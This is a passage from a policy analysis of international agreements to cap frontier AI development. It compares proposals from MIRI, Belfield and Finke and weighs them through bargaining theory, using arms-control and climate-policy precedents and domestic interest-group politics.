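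The proposals cover other costs and gains in less detail. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, could fund the research. They add that American chip companies could sell more abroad if governments checked how buyers used the chips instead of banning sales to whole countries. They argue that states would sign because verification removes the fear of being the only one to hold back. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that the United States would not need an agreement, at least in the short term. If it kept its lead through export controls and strong protection of its models, it could govern frontier AI by domestic law. A leading state with that option would sign only if an agreement served it better, and improved verification alone might not be enough.

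### Chips in return for regulation

Other designs would let frontier development continue under supervision. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows two institutions from nuclear policy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites. An International AI Agency would likewise set safety standards for frontier AI, inspect the largest data centres, and help members benefit from the technology. National regulators would apply special scrutiny to systems trained with at least about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which MIRI would ban training. They would raise the threshold over time so that it still covered only a few systems.

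The second institution, Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, would give the agency its leverage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that lack IAEA safeguards. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would similarly refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. They would start with a registry that gives each chip an identity number, then add random audits and security features in the chips. They would withhold chips from states outside the system only after taking these steps.

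Belfield expects this to be effective because chips go out of date in a few years or even months, so a state cannot simply stockpile them. In the tariff model's terms, a violator would lose the benefit of the agreement in every period that it remained cut off. But the threat has little force against the countries that control the supply, which Belfield lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield considers it an advantage that the scheme needs the active participation of so few countries.

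Belfield is more explicit than MIRI about which states would benefit. The agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and fear of espionage. China would stay under export controls, which might be eased if it showed that it met the standards. Belfield concedes that the agreement might create an unfair divide between states allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not, a long-standing complaint about the NPT. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large importers of chips, might resent it. A further proposal, for the United States and its allies to carry out frontier training in a joint project with companies, would deepen the divide.

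AI companies would pay to comply with the rules, but Belfield expects this to be a small fraction of what they spend on development. For poorer countries, the paper cites French proposals for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a scheme to finance computing infrastructure. The allies would sign because they fear unsafe systems and don't want less regulated competitors to undercut them, while all other countries would sign to get chips.

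Robert Trager and colleagues had already proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023. Their International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, as existing bodies do in civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. As Belfield notes, an agency modelled on the IAEA would instead monitor individual companies and data centres, although there is no sharp line between the two approaches. Certifying jurisdictions would leave most of the policing, and presumably its cost, to national governments. Members of the organization would ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions if the goods had AI anywhere in their supply chains, and would control exports of specialized chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. States would therefore seek certification to keep selling such goods abroad and buying chips. The states with the largest markets and those that control the supply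 of chips would have the most influence, and other members would find it very expensive to apply the restrictions to the United States or China if either refused to take part.

### Ending the limits

A government may accept a five-year cap but refuse a fifty-year one. The MIRI draft sets no end date, but suggests that members might lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Finke looked for precedents in eight cases, including the nuclear treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the ozone agreements. None of them sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with members who want to leave before then.

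Finke judges the possible conditions by how well they track the risk, how easily states can tell they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed date is easy to verify but is unrelated to the risk. Progress in safety research tracks the risk much better, but experts do not yet agree on how much progress would be enough.

Finke would postpone that decision while the cap is in force. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The Vienna Convention also postponed the hard decisions, but it set no limits in the meantime, and Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for that.

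A member could leave earlier, in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke derives this figure from a scenario in which an outsider buys enough chips to catch up and starts to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt site was 12 months, but a developer had already completed one frontier facility in about four. With a longer notice period, the cap might still bind members when the outsider was ready to train. Four months would be too long if outsiders learned to build faster or needed only a smaller site. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

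MIRI proposes a 12-month notice period for withdrawal and Finke proposes four months because they have different concerns. MIRI would use the period to take away a departing member's chips so that it cannot race. Finke wants members to keep their existing lead over an outsider. Finke also assumes that members could not shut down each other's chips and would comply mainly out of concern for their reputation. An enforcement theorist would expect reputation to be too weak to secure compliance with an agreement this deep.

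Finke's recommendation contains no payments between states. It assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they hold similar views of the economic benefits they would forgo. They would sign because they all face the danger. Finke recognizes that companies with money at stake would push to have the conditions declared met whatever the real risk. Governments would also have reasons to bargain in the fifth year, because a state that expected to do well in a race would lose less if the talks collapsed and so could hold out for conditions that suited it.

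## The case that states disagree over terms more than they fear cheating

During the 1980s, many political scientists blamed failures of cooperation between states on the fear of cheating. They modelled trade, arms control and other problems as repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and concluded that cooperation could last if each side could detect violations and retaliate. Distributional theorists replied that governments usually have several possible agreements to choose from, any of which would leave them all better off than no agreement, and that negotiations stall over which one to sign.

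### Power and the choice of terms

Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), makes this case from the history of broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing other countries from satellites). He argues that states in these fields disagreed over which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, and that their relative power decided the matter. In his view, they were not trapped in an outcome that all of them disliked, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

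States never agreed on common rules for radio broadcasting or remote sensing, because they disagreed on basic principles and powerful states could act without the consent of weaker ones. A country with a satellite can photograph its neighbours without their permission. But two radio transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, so even a powerful state needs others to keep off its channels. States did agree on rules for radio frequencies and telecommunications, and they changed those rules as power shifted between them.

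Frontier AI could resemble either case. If the leading state can develop it safely alone, a trailing state has little to bargain with, much like a country without satellites. If a careless project anywhere could harm everyone, any state with enough chips can endanger the rest, so the leading state has to offer terms those states will accept.

### Why a lasting deal can take longer to reach

Krasner thought disputes over terms were more common than problems of cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, considers this the wrong comparison because nearly every agreement involves a dispute over terms and then a risk of cheating. In his model, two states first bargain over two deals. Each deal favours a different state, but both states prefer either deal to none. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both go without the benefits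 of an agreement while they wait. Once one yields, they carry out the deal in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a state can gain by cheating until the other notices and stops cooperating for good.

Governments bargain knowing that each side will later be tempted to cheat. They have no reason to bargain seriously if neither deal would survive that temptation, and nothing to bargain over if only one would. They have a reason to hold out only when both deals would last.

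Whether a deal lasts depends partly on its terms, because a more uneven split of the benefits requires cheating to be detected sooner. Suppose that cooperation produces benefits worth 1 a year for two states to share, that a state that cheats gets 10 a year until the other notices, that each state loses 1 a year without an agreement, and that both discount the future at 10 percent a year. The numbers are invented, but the condition for compliance is Fearon's. If the states split the benefits evenly, each will comply as long as the other would notice cheating within about 18 months. If one state gets none of the benefits and gains only by avoiding the loss from having no agreement, it will comply only if the other would notice within about 11 months.

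The model also gives the length of the stand-off. Let *d* be the yearly difference, for each state, between the deal it prefers and the other one. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be what the lack of an agreement costs each state per year, and *r* the rate at which they discount the future. If the two don't settle at once, the expected wait is

*d* ÷ [*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *d*)].

In one of Fearon's examples, *d* is 1, each cost is 5 and the discount rate, *r*, is 10 percent a year. The expected wait is one year, but it rises to five years if *r* falls to 2 percent. A low discount rate means that governments value the future almost as much as the present, perhaps because they expect the agreement to last. Holding out is worth more because the winner of the stand-off will enjoy its better terms for a long time, and another month of waiting matters less.

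In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, the threat of losing the treaty deters states from cheating only if they care about the future. Fearon agrees, but adds that the same concern makes each state less willing to yield on terms. His formula for how long states hold out does not include the speed of detection, so better inspections would not prolong a dispute over which of two deals to adopt if both were already enforceable. But better inspections can start a dispute by making more deals enforceable, which gives governments something to hold out for.

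By this reasoning, MIRI's draft would be especially hard to negotiate, because it might last for decades and a member that left would lose its large chip clusters. Finke's five-year cap should be easier to negotiate, since Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperating will last only a limited time. That advantage shrinks if governments expect the first five years to set the pattern for what follows.

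The restriction to two deals is the model's weakest point. Real negotiators can compromise between the two, and in standard bargaining models they do so immediately if each knows how badly the other needs an agreement. When they don't know, stand-offs can return. A government that can easily live without a deal shows this by waiting longer than a more desperate government could, even one that sounded just as stubborn.

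### Arms talks and trade talks

Fearon's main historical case is the arms race of the early Cold War. In the 1950s, neither superpower could monitor limits on weapons without inspectors on the ground, and Soviet leaders would not admit them. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that inspectors would spy, Nikita Khrushchev answered that a mouse in a room with cheese will go for the cheese. The two sides did little serious bargaining, as the model predicts for deals that nobody can enforce. Reconnaissance satellites solved much of the monitoring problem in the early 1960s. In the talks that led to the agreements of 1972, the main obstacles were disagreements over the number and placement of missile defences and over which offensive missiles would count.

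Fearon suspects that terms mattered more than monitoring even in the 1950s. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States "its maximum bargaining power". He did not want to give up that power for little in return. Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive, but he expected the Soviet Union to yield first.

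Trade negotiators behaved similarly. In the Kennedy Round of GATT talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, two rounds later, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

These cases show that disputes over terms can be long and costly, but they can't show that such disputes block more agreements than the fear of cheating does. As Fearon points out, governments rarely open serious talks on deals they expect others to break, so anyone who studies negotiations will find little evidence of that fear. He recommends following an issue over time, including the years when nobody negotiated.

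Economic sanctions also provide evidence against the distributional theory. Drezner (2000) concludes that international sanctions fail mainly because companies and governments evade them, not because of bargaining problems. Belfield's plan to withhold chips from states that break the rules could fail the same way, since it relies on several supplier countries to keep refusing profitable sales.

### Rivals who watch each other's gains

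A state may also reject a deal because it would help a rival too much. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argues that theorists who focus on cheating overlook this. Grieco's central claim, quoted by Lieshout, is that a state will decline to join an arrangement, or will leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if its own gains are large. Grieco reasons that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each must consider what a stronger partner might do to it later.

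Some theorists regard the distinction between absolute and relative gains as a distraction. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay on bargaining theory, argues that every gain from dividing a good is relative, because a better share for one side is a worse share for the other. That is true of any move along the Pareto frontier, but two states that stop racing can both gain by moving to the frontier from inside it.

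Fearon distinguishes Grieco's problem from ordinary hard bargaining. A government that only wants better terms will accept worse ones once waiting does it too much harm, but one that fears its partner's future strength might refuse every division on offer, because the partner can't credibly promise not to use that strength. The threat of retaliation might not help, since the government could by then be too weak to carry it out. But Fearon asks why the two could not divide the gains so that the balance of power stayed the same. He suggests that they would fail to do so only if they also disagreed over terms, or were very unsure how the agreement would affect their power. He sees little sign that fear of later coercion drove the American-European trade disputes that Grieco studied.

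Frontier AI may meet the condition about uncertainty, because nobody knows how much military or economic power a few months' lead will bring. The problem is worst when the balance of power is already shifting. Tingley, who studies bargaining between parties whose strength changes over time, finds that war can become more likely when they expect to keep dealing with each other, because the declining party has more to fear from a long future in which its rival is stronger. A leading state might reject the Catch-up draft for this reason, even if parity today would do it no harm.

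Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern for relative gains can block cooperation between two states, but he argues that it matters much less among more than two. The earlier Freeze draft illustrates the two-state case. The trailing state gained 1 and its only rival gained 2, so the trailing state refused when *w*, the fraction of the rival's gain that it subtracts from its own, exceeded one half.

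Now suppose the trailing state has three equally important rivals and compares itself with their average, but only one of them, the leading state, signs. The rivals gain two-thirds of a point on average, so signing is worth 1 − 2*w*/3 to the trailing state, which is positive even when *w* is 1. If the trailing state refused, it would miss a chance to gain on the two rivals that don't sign.

Snidal's argument is less reassuring for frontier AI while two states are far ahead of the rest, because that is close to the case in which he agrees with Grieco. The argument would apply more strongly if several other countries reached the frontier.

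### Five battleships to three

The naval powers of the 1920s had to agree on relative strength before they could agree on anything else. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the main naval powers stop building battleships and battle cruisers, scrap many of those they had, and fix the size of their fleets in proportion to their existing strength. The resulting treaty of 1922 limited total tonnage to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3. France and Italy each got about 1.67 on the same scale.

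Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total because its naval planners believed that a fleet of that size could defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. They thought one with 60 percent probably could not.

Two things helped the negotiators settle. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept 60 percent if it had to, so the American delegation could safely hold out for that figure. In Fearon's terms, this removed American uncertainty about Japan's limit. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Japan could then accept a smaller fleet more safely, because an American fleet would have to fight far from a well-defended base.

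The ratio remained a grievance in the Japanese navy. In 1934 Japan demanded that all the main powers have the same upper limit. The United States and Britain refused, arguing that they had more than one ocean to defend, whereas Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific and would be stronger there under an equal limit. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

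Navies broke the treaty's limits on individual ships, as Downs and colleagues stress, so cheating was a real problem. But the main dispute in the 1921 talks was over the ratio between fleets, and Japan later left the treaty because of it. That ratio was also easier to define than its equivalent in AI would be, because battleships took years to build and were easy to count, while the power of an AI system depends on methods and data as well as chips.

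### Who has what in frontier AI

States would enter negotiations on frontier AI from very unequal positions. American systems are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the estimate Finke uses, and the United States has far more AI data centres and advanced chips than China. Finke assumes that a current frontier training run is roughly the size that a single large American data centre can perform.

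The supply chain adds to the American advantage because TSMC and ASML are based in Taiwan and the Netherlands, both close American partners. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the United States designed its controls on chip exports to China explicitly to protect its advantage in AI.

Export controls also weaken China's bargaining position by lowering what it can expect from a race, and the United States could offer to relax them in return for better terms. But they may equally persuade American officials to wait, as Dulles did, in the belief that time favors the United States. Chinese officials might also prefer to wait if they expected their own chip industry to catch up. When both governments think waiting will improve their position, neither has much reason to concede.

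Most other countries have almost no computing power for frontier AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between the few states that develop frontier systems and the many that use systems made elsewhere. Some of the states in the second group still lack the infrastructure for basic adoption. The gap leaves most decisions about safety to a handful of governments and weakens the other states' bargaining position. Fearon notes that a state that holds out in talks among many parties risks being left out of the deal. France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the 1980s, when the European Community was negotiating its single market. The United States and China could make the same threat to almost any other country, but not to each other.

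### Three rules for a cap

Negotiators could write the Freeze and Catch-up drafts as limits on training compute, or choose an equal cap, which sets one limit for all states. The table gives the main effect of each option on three kinds of state.

| | United States (leading) | China (trailing) | States with little AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | Keeps most of its lead | Remains behind but no longer has to race | Shut out of frontier development |
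| Equal cap below today's frontier | Can't use its extra chips for larger training runs | Can match the largest permitted run | May be able to afford the largest permitted run |
| Catch-up cap | Gives up its lead | Reaches parity | Still shut out, now behind two equal leaders |

All three groups would also gain whatever safety the rule brought. For states with little AI computing, this may be most of the benefit.

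The freeze is close to Hughes's formula of existing strength and would suit the leading state, though it might not preserve the gap in capability. Both states could still improve their methods, and the trailing state might narrow the gap by learning from published research. A government confident of closing the gap in a race would find the freeze a poor offer, but one that expected export controls to widen the gap might welcome it.

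Small states gain more from an equal cap if it is low, because a high one would put the permitted frontier beyond what most of them can afford. The MIRI team's draft limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. By the team's figures for chip speed and price, about 380 H100 chips could finish a run of that size in a month, and they would have cost around $12 million in 2025. Many countries could afford that, if the rules let them buy the chips. Belfield would begin special scrutiny at 10²⁶ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of that size would take some 38,000 chips costing $1.2 billion, not counting buildings and electricity.

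Even a low equal cap would leave the leading state with some advantages. It could keep the larger models it had already trained, unless the agreement required it to delete them, and use its extra chips to run more copies of them. A Chinese negotiator might therefore also ask for limits on existing models or on total chips.

If the equal cap is above today's frontier, it works like a catch-up cap with a delay. The leading state reaches the cap first and has to stop, and the trailing state reaches it some months later. American negotiators could find this easier to accept than an immediate catch-up cap, because the rule is the same for everyone and nobody has to wait at the start.

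A catch-up cap would require the most from the leading state. At its present pace, China would need about seven months to reach the current American level, and during that time only China would be allowed to advance. The United States would also have to trust China to stop at parity, when it would have the staff, chips and momentum to go further. Inspectors would be most important at that point, so the terms most generous to the trailing state would also need the best verification.

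Negotiators often settle on a solution that stands out as natural, and Fearon thinks international institutions can help to create one. In negotiations over frontier AI, at least two solutions stand out. The leading state has reason to call terms based on existing strength fair, while the trailing state has reason to say the same of equal terms, as the United States and Japan did in the 1930s.

### Cooperation that costs little

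Some forms of cooperation barely affect the balance between states. Something is a public good if nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Blomquist and colleagues ask whether AI safety is a public good. It might largely be one, because a lower risk of catastrophe benefits every country, including those that pay nothing towards it. States and companies therefore have a reason to free-ride by spending too little on safety.

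But a good that everyone shares can still burden some states much more than others. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety rules could hold back poor countries that want to use AI against poverty. They also note that a few powerful states may gain enough from safety to provide it themselves. Those states could enforce standards that protect everyone and also preserve their own technological lead. In Krasner's terms, the powerful states would have chosen a point on the Pareto frontier for everyone else. Such states might still race one another if each acted alone.

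Bucknall and colleagues look for areas of safety research in which rivals could cooperate without giving much away. They consider four dangers of joint work: it could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give a partner an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols may be particularly suitable. They concentrate on the risks of cooperation and do not try to measure the benefits.

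Rival states have cooperated on nuclear safety and verification before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. The two countries later tested nuclear verification methods together, which helped their arms-control talks.

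If Bucknall and colleagues are right, rivals can make progress on the tools that compliance theorists want before they agree on a cap. A distributional theorist could accept this and still doubt that it would lead to a cap, because joint research on inspections doesn't require either state to give up its place in the race. But actual inspections could expose the secrets of the leading state's companies, and the trailing state might suspect, as Khrushchev did, that the inspectors had come to spy.

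### If everyone would lose

The most serious objection to the distributional theory is that an AI catastrophe would harm all states alike. A government that expected an AI race to end in human extinction would have no reason to care which state was ahead.

The Freeze example supports much of this objection, because a one-point difference between the states' gains matters less when both have more to lose from a race. Suppose that fear of disaster lowers the race payoff from 2 to 0 for both states. The trailing state then gains 3 from Freeze and the leading state gains 4, so the trailing state refuses only if *w* is above three-quarters, instead of one half. If the race payoff falls to −6, the gains are 9 and 10, and the trailing state refuses only if *w* is above nine-tenths.

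Fearon's formula also predicts a shorter stand-off when costs are higher. In his example, the expected wait is one year if each state's costs are 5 a year, and about five weeks if they are 50.

However, even with this danger, the two governments disagree over which draft to sign, because Freeze is still worth a point more than Catch-up to the leading state and a point less to the trailing state. In Fearon's model with hidden costs, the state with less to lose from having no agreement holds out longer and usually gets its way. If American leaders accepted MIRI's argument that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is reason enough to stop, and Chinese leaders did not, China could insist on Catch-up. Each government therefore has a reason to appear less frightened than it is.

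Governments may also disagree about where the danger comes from. A government that trusts its own developers and considers its rival reckless will want the rival to stop, but will see less need to stop its own development. Both sides would still suffer in a catastrophe, but that government would value its rival's restraint more than its own.

The objection therefore depends on how likely and how soon governments think disaster is. If two governments were both convinced that a race would destroy them within a year or two, either would probably sign the other's draft. If they think disaster is possible but unlikely, or many years away, the differences between their drafts can still delay an agreement.

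The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave the United States and the Soviet Union good reason to fear a shared catastrophe. Finke cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war had been at least one in three. By then the two governments had spent years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and were stuck on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow and how inspectors would carry them out. In the summer of 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, for which American senators still demanded inspections.

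## The case that the conflict runs between firms and interest groups inside countries

President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate as well as Khrushchev's agreement to ban nuclear tests in 1963. The choice between the Freeze and Catch-up drafts leaves out domestic politics because it treats each state as one player with one payoff. A cap could benefit the United States as a whole but ruin an American company with enough influence to stop it. Some distributional theorists therefore expect the decisive conflict to be inside countries, between the groups that an agreement would help and those it would hurt. They developed this version of the theory by studying climate policy.

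### Three predictions about climate policy

Researchers usually model climate change as a free-riding problem, in which each government would rather leave costly emissions cuts to others. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, think the evidence for this model is weak compared with its influence. In their view, climate policy mostly reflects domestic conflicts between the winners and losers from reform.

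They test three predictions of a strong version of the free-riding theory. The first is that governments will do little until an international institution protects them from free-riders. The second is that governments will reciprocate, doing more when others do more and less when others do less. The third is that if a pivotal country such as the United States defects, others will follow.

Aklin and Mildenberger conclude from quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty against free-riding is in place. Some well-known episodes fit this conclusion. Finland, Norway and Sweden introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before governments had adopted the United Nations climate convention. In 2001, President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding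 limits on emissions. The other members brought it into force anyway in 2005, and the European Union began its emissions trading system the same year.

Canada is a harder case because both explanations fit it. It announced in 2011 that it would leave the protocol, and its environment minister complained that the treaty didn't cover the United States or China, which suggests reciprocity. But Canada also has a large oil industry, and pressure from oil producers could explain the exit equally well. Aklin and Mildenberger think this difficulty is general, because even milder claims about free-riding usually predict the same behaviour as a theory of domestic conflict. They therefore argue only that one can explain the record without free-riding, not that free-riding played no part.

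### What a free-riding model actually implies

In *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reject the test, arguing that standard models of collective action do not imply that governments reciprocate or that they wait for a formal agreement. If so, evidence against those two predictions cannot show whether the models are right.

A model from Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, helps to show why. Each government cares only about its own residents. Let *P* be a country's population, *a* the amount by which each resident cuts emissions, and *A* the total cut by all countries. Each resident pays a cost *c*(*a*) and enjoys a benefit *b*(*A*). The government does best by cutting until

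*P* × *b*′(*A*) = *c*′(*a*),

where *b*′ and *c*′ are the benefit and cost of a small further cut. The left side is what each resident would gain if everyone in the country cut a little more, and the right side is what it would cost each of them.

This government free-rides because it ignores the benefit to foreigners. It will still make some cuts without a treaty, as long as the first ones are cheap enough, but it has no reason to match what other countries do. If each further ton cut brings the same benefit however much the world has already cut, the government can ignore other countries' policies. If the benefit of each further ton falls as the world cuts more, it will cut less when others cut more. In that case, a large country's defection makes further cuts more valuable, which gives the remaining governments reason to cut slightly more. Under this model, Europe's decision to carry on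 after the United States rejected Kyoto is not evidence against free-riding.

Reciprocity is a feature of models like the tariff treaty of Downs and colleagues, in which each state cooperates only because the other would stop if it didn't. The evidence in Aklin and Mildenberger therefore counts against the idea that mutual threats sustain climate policy. It is much weaker evidence against the simpler idea that each country does too little because it ignores the harm to others.

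Aklin and Mildenberger stood by their position in a reply in the same volume of the journal, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Their demand for evidence is reasonable. A theory of free-riding that is compatible both with governments acting alone and with governments ignoring each other gets no support from lax climate policies, which many other theories could also explain. To settle the matter, someone has to find a prediction that follows only from free-riding.

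### Sweden and the United States

Schmidt and colleagues think they have found one in the equation above. Because *P* multiplies the benefit, a large country captures more of the gain from its own cuts and should set a higher carbon price. If countries differed only in population, their carbon prices would be proportional to it, and the United States, with more than thirty times as many people as Sweden, would have a price more than thirty times as high. But Sweden has one of the highest carbon taxes in the world, and the United States has no national carbon price.

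A single pair of countries is weak evidence, so Schmidt and colleagues used carbon prices from countries around the world in 2020. They weighted each country's price by the emissions it covered and controlled for income per head, expected climate damage and other differences. They found no tendency for more populous countries to charge more. Allowing countries to form a climate coalition doesn't explain this result, because in their model at most two countries join, typically the two largest, which should make the effect of size even stronger.

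This is better evidence than the three predictions provide, but it has gaps. A government can cut emissions through subsidies and regulations that don't show up in a carbon price. The result also doesn't show what does hold governments back. Schmidt and colleagues list lobbying, vested interests, conflicts over distribution and weak public support, all of which fit the domestic theory. But they also list the fear that industries will lose business to foreign competitors, a risk that depends on what other countries do.

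Other studies they review point more directly to domestic opponents. Kornek and colleagues surveyed experts from the United Nations climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The experts rated opposition from special interests, such as emission-intensive industries, as the most important obstacle overall and ranked free-riding below most other options. Levi and colleagues compared more than 200 national and subnational jurisdictions and found that heavy fossil fuel consumption was a key barrier to carbon pricing.

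*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* provides some evidence on the other side. It compares countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement on climate change with emissions forecasts made just before the pledges. For every ton the United States promised to cut in 2030, other countries promised to cut 3.9 tons under the original pledges and between 2.5 and 3 tons under the updated ones. The analysis treats this as a sign that American commitments can lead other countries to make their own. But the rest of the world emits several times as much as the United States, so the ratio would probably exceed one even if every other government had ignored the American pledge, and it is also easier to pledge cuts than to make them.

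Governments cite both collective action and domestic conflict when they explain their climate policies. Aldal, in *Exploring the problem structure of policy making*, read the public statements of the five states that strengthened their Paris pledges in 2022: Australia, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. They talked about collective action more often at international meetings than at home, and the two democracies mentioned domestic conflict more than the others did. Officials choose their words for an audience, so this is weak evidence of their motives, but it suggests that anyone who studies only diplomatic speeches will learn too little about domestic politics.

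### When a policy makes property worthless

If domestic opponents matter this much, a theory should explain who they are and when they win. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) starts from asset revaluation, which is a change in the value of what people or firms own, caused by a policy or by the harm the policy addresses. The paper defines assets broadly, so a coal miner's skills count as well as the mine.

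Decarbonization lowers the value of assets that speed up climate change, such as oil fields and cattle farms, and continued warming lowers the value of assets exposed to it, such as coastal houses and fisheries. Many owners hold both kinds, and their politics depends on the mix and on how easily they can change it. An oil company will fight decarbonization much harder than a bank that owns oil shares, because the bank can sell its shares in an afternoon, while the company's capital is in reserves, refineries and drilling equipment that have few other uses.

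Owners with more valuable assets also have more political power. They can pay for lobbying, and officials hesitate to damage an important industry even when it doesn't lobby. A policy that changes the value of assets therefore changes who has more influence over the next policy. Suppose that oil and coal owners hold assets worth 60, that owners of property threatened by warming hold 40, and that the richer group gets its way. If the oil and coal owners block a climate law, warming might reduce the other side's assets to 35, which makes the next law harder to pass. But if an election or a disaster lets the poorer group win once, and the new law reduces the oil and coal owners' assets to 35, the law's supporters are now the richer group. A policy can thus strengthen its own supporters, which is why both sides fight so hard over the first step.

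Colgan and colleagues call the contest "existential" when a group could completely lose something of central importance. It is harder to bargain over whether a coal town or an island state will survive than over slightly lower wages. Compensation sometimes helps. When Britain abolished slavery, Parliament paid the slave owners, whereas in the United States bargaining failed and a civil war followed.

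The theory also distinguishes free-riding from obstruction. According to Colgan and colleagues, Saudi Arabia has worked to undermine the IPCC's report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free-rider would have no reason to do this, because it wants other countries to cut emissions, but a state that sells oil would lose money if other countries burned less of it. An agreement with strong inspections and severe penalties would not win over such a state, and would probably make it more determined to prevent the agreement.

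Asset revaluation can also create support for a treaty. For example, a ban on CFCs was likely to raise the value of the substitutes that American chemical companies had developed.

### Who owns what in frontier AI

Colgan and colleagues write about climate change, so applying their argument to AI means reasoning by analogy. A low compute cap, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI draft, would probably change the value of several groups' assets as follows.

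| Group | What a low cap would take away | What it might protect |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | The value of larger future models | Existing models, which no new rival could surpass |
| Chip makers | Sales for ever larger training runs | Sales for running existing models, if inspectors can tell the two uses apart |
| Cloud firms | Income from large training runs | Rent from owners who have to move small clusters into monitored data centres |
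| Open-weight developers, who publish models for anyone to download | New models good enough to compete | Very little, since anyone can already copy their existing models |
| Investors | Share prices that assume rapid progress | Other holdings that an AI disaster would damage |
| Workers whose tasks AI may take over | Better tools, and perhaps higher pay for those who use them | Jobs that more capable systems might eliminate |

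The details of a cap could turn supporters into opponents. A chip maker might tolerate a limit on training if it could keep selling chips for other uses, but it would resist a rule to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't determine. A large cloud company might profit from the MIRI draft's limit on undeclared clusters, because many small owners would need somewhere to put their chips.

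Companies with a large stake in AI's growth also have unusual political power. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) observes that a few firms control the main chokepoints of frontier AI (compute, cloud services, model development and deployment), and that much of the economy now depends on their success. Officials who fear falling share prices may protect these companies without being asked. Governments may also depend on the companies for expertise. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models of 2022, and that about 70 percent of people with new AI doctorates went into industry, up from 20 percent two decades earlier.

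*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025) gives this shift of power as the reason to suspect that the most important divide in AI runs between public and private actors, not between East and West or North and South. But states can still override powerful firms. The US government imposed export controls on chips even though they reduced the market for American chip makers. Chesterman's 2026 essay treats those controls as proof that some governments keep real power over the industry.

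Climate politics differs from AI politics partly because oil fields and power stations last for decades, whereas advanced chips go out of date within a few years. If a cap were announced three years ahead, most of the chips it made worthless would have had little value left anyway. Most of the loss would be profits that investors had expected from future models. That loss could still be enormous, but it would be harder to calculate, and so harder to compensate, than the loss from closing a mine.

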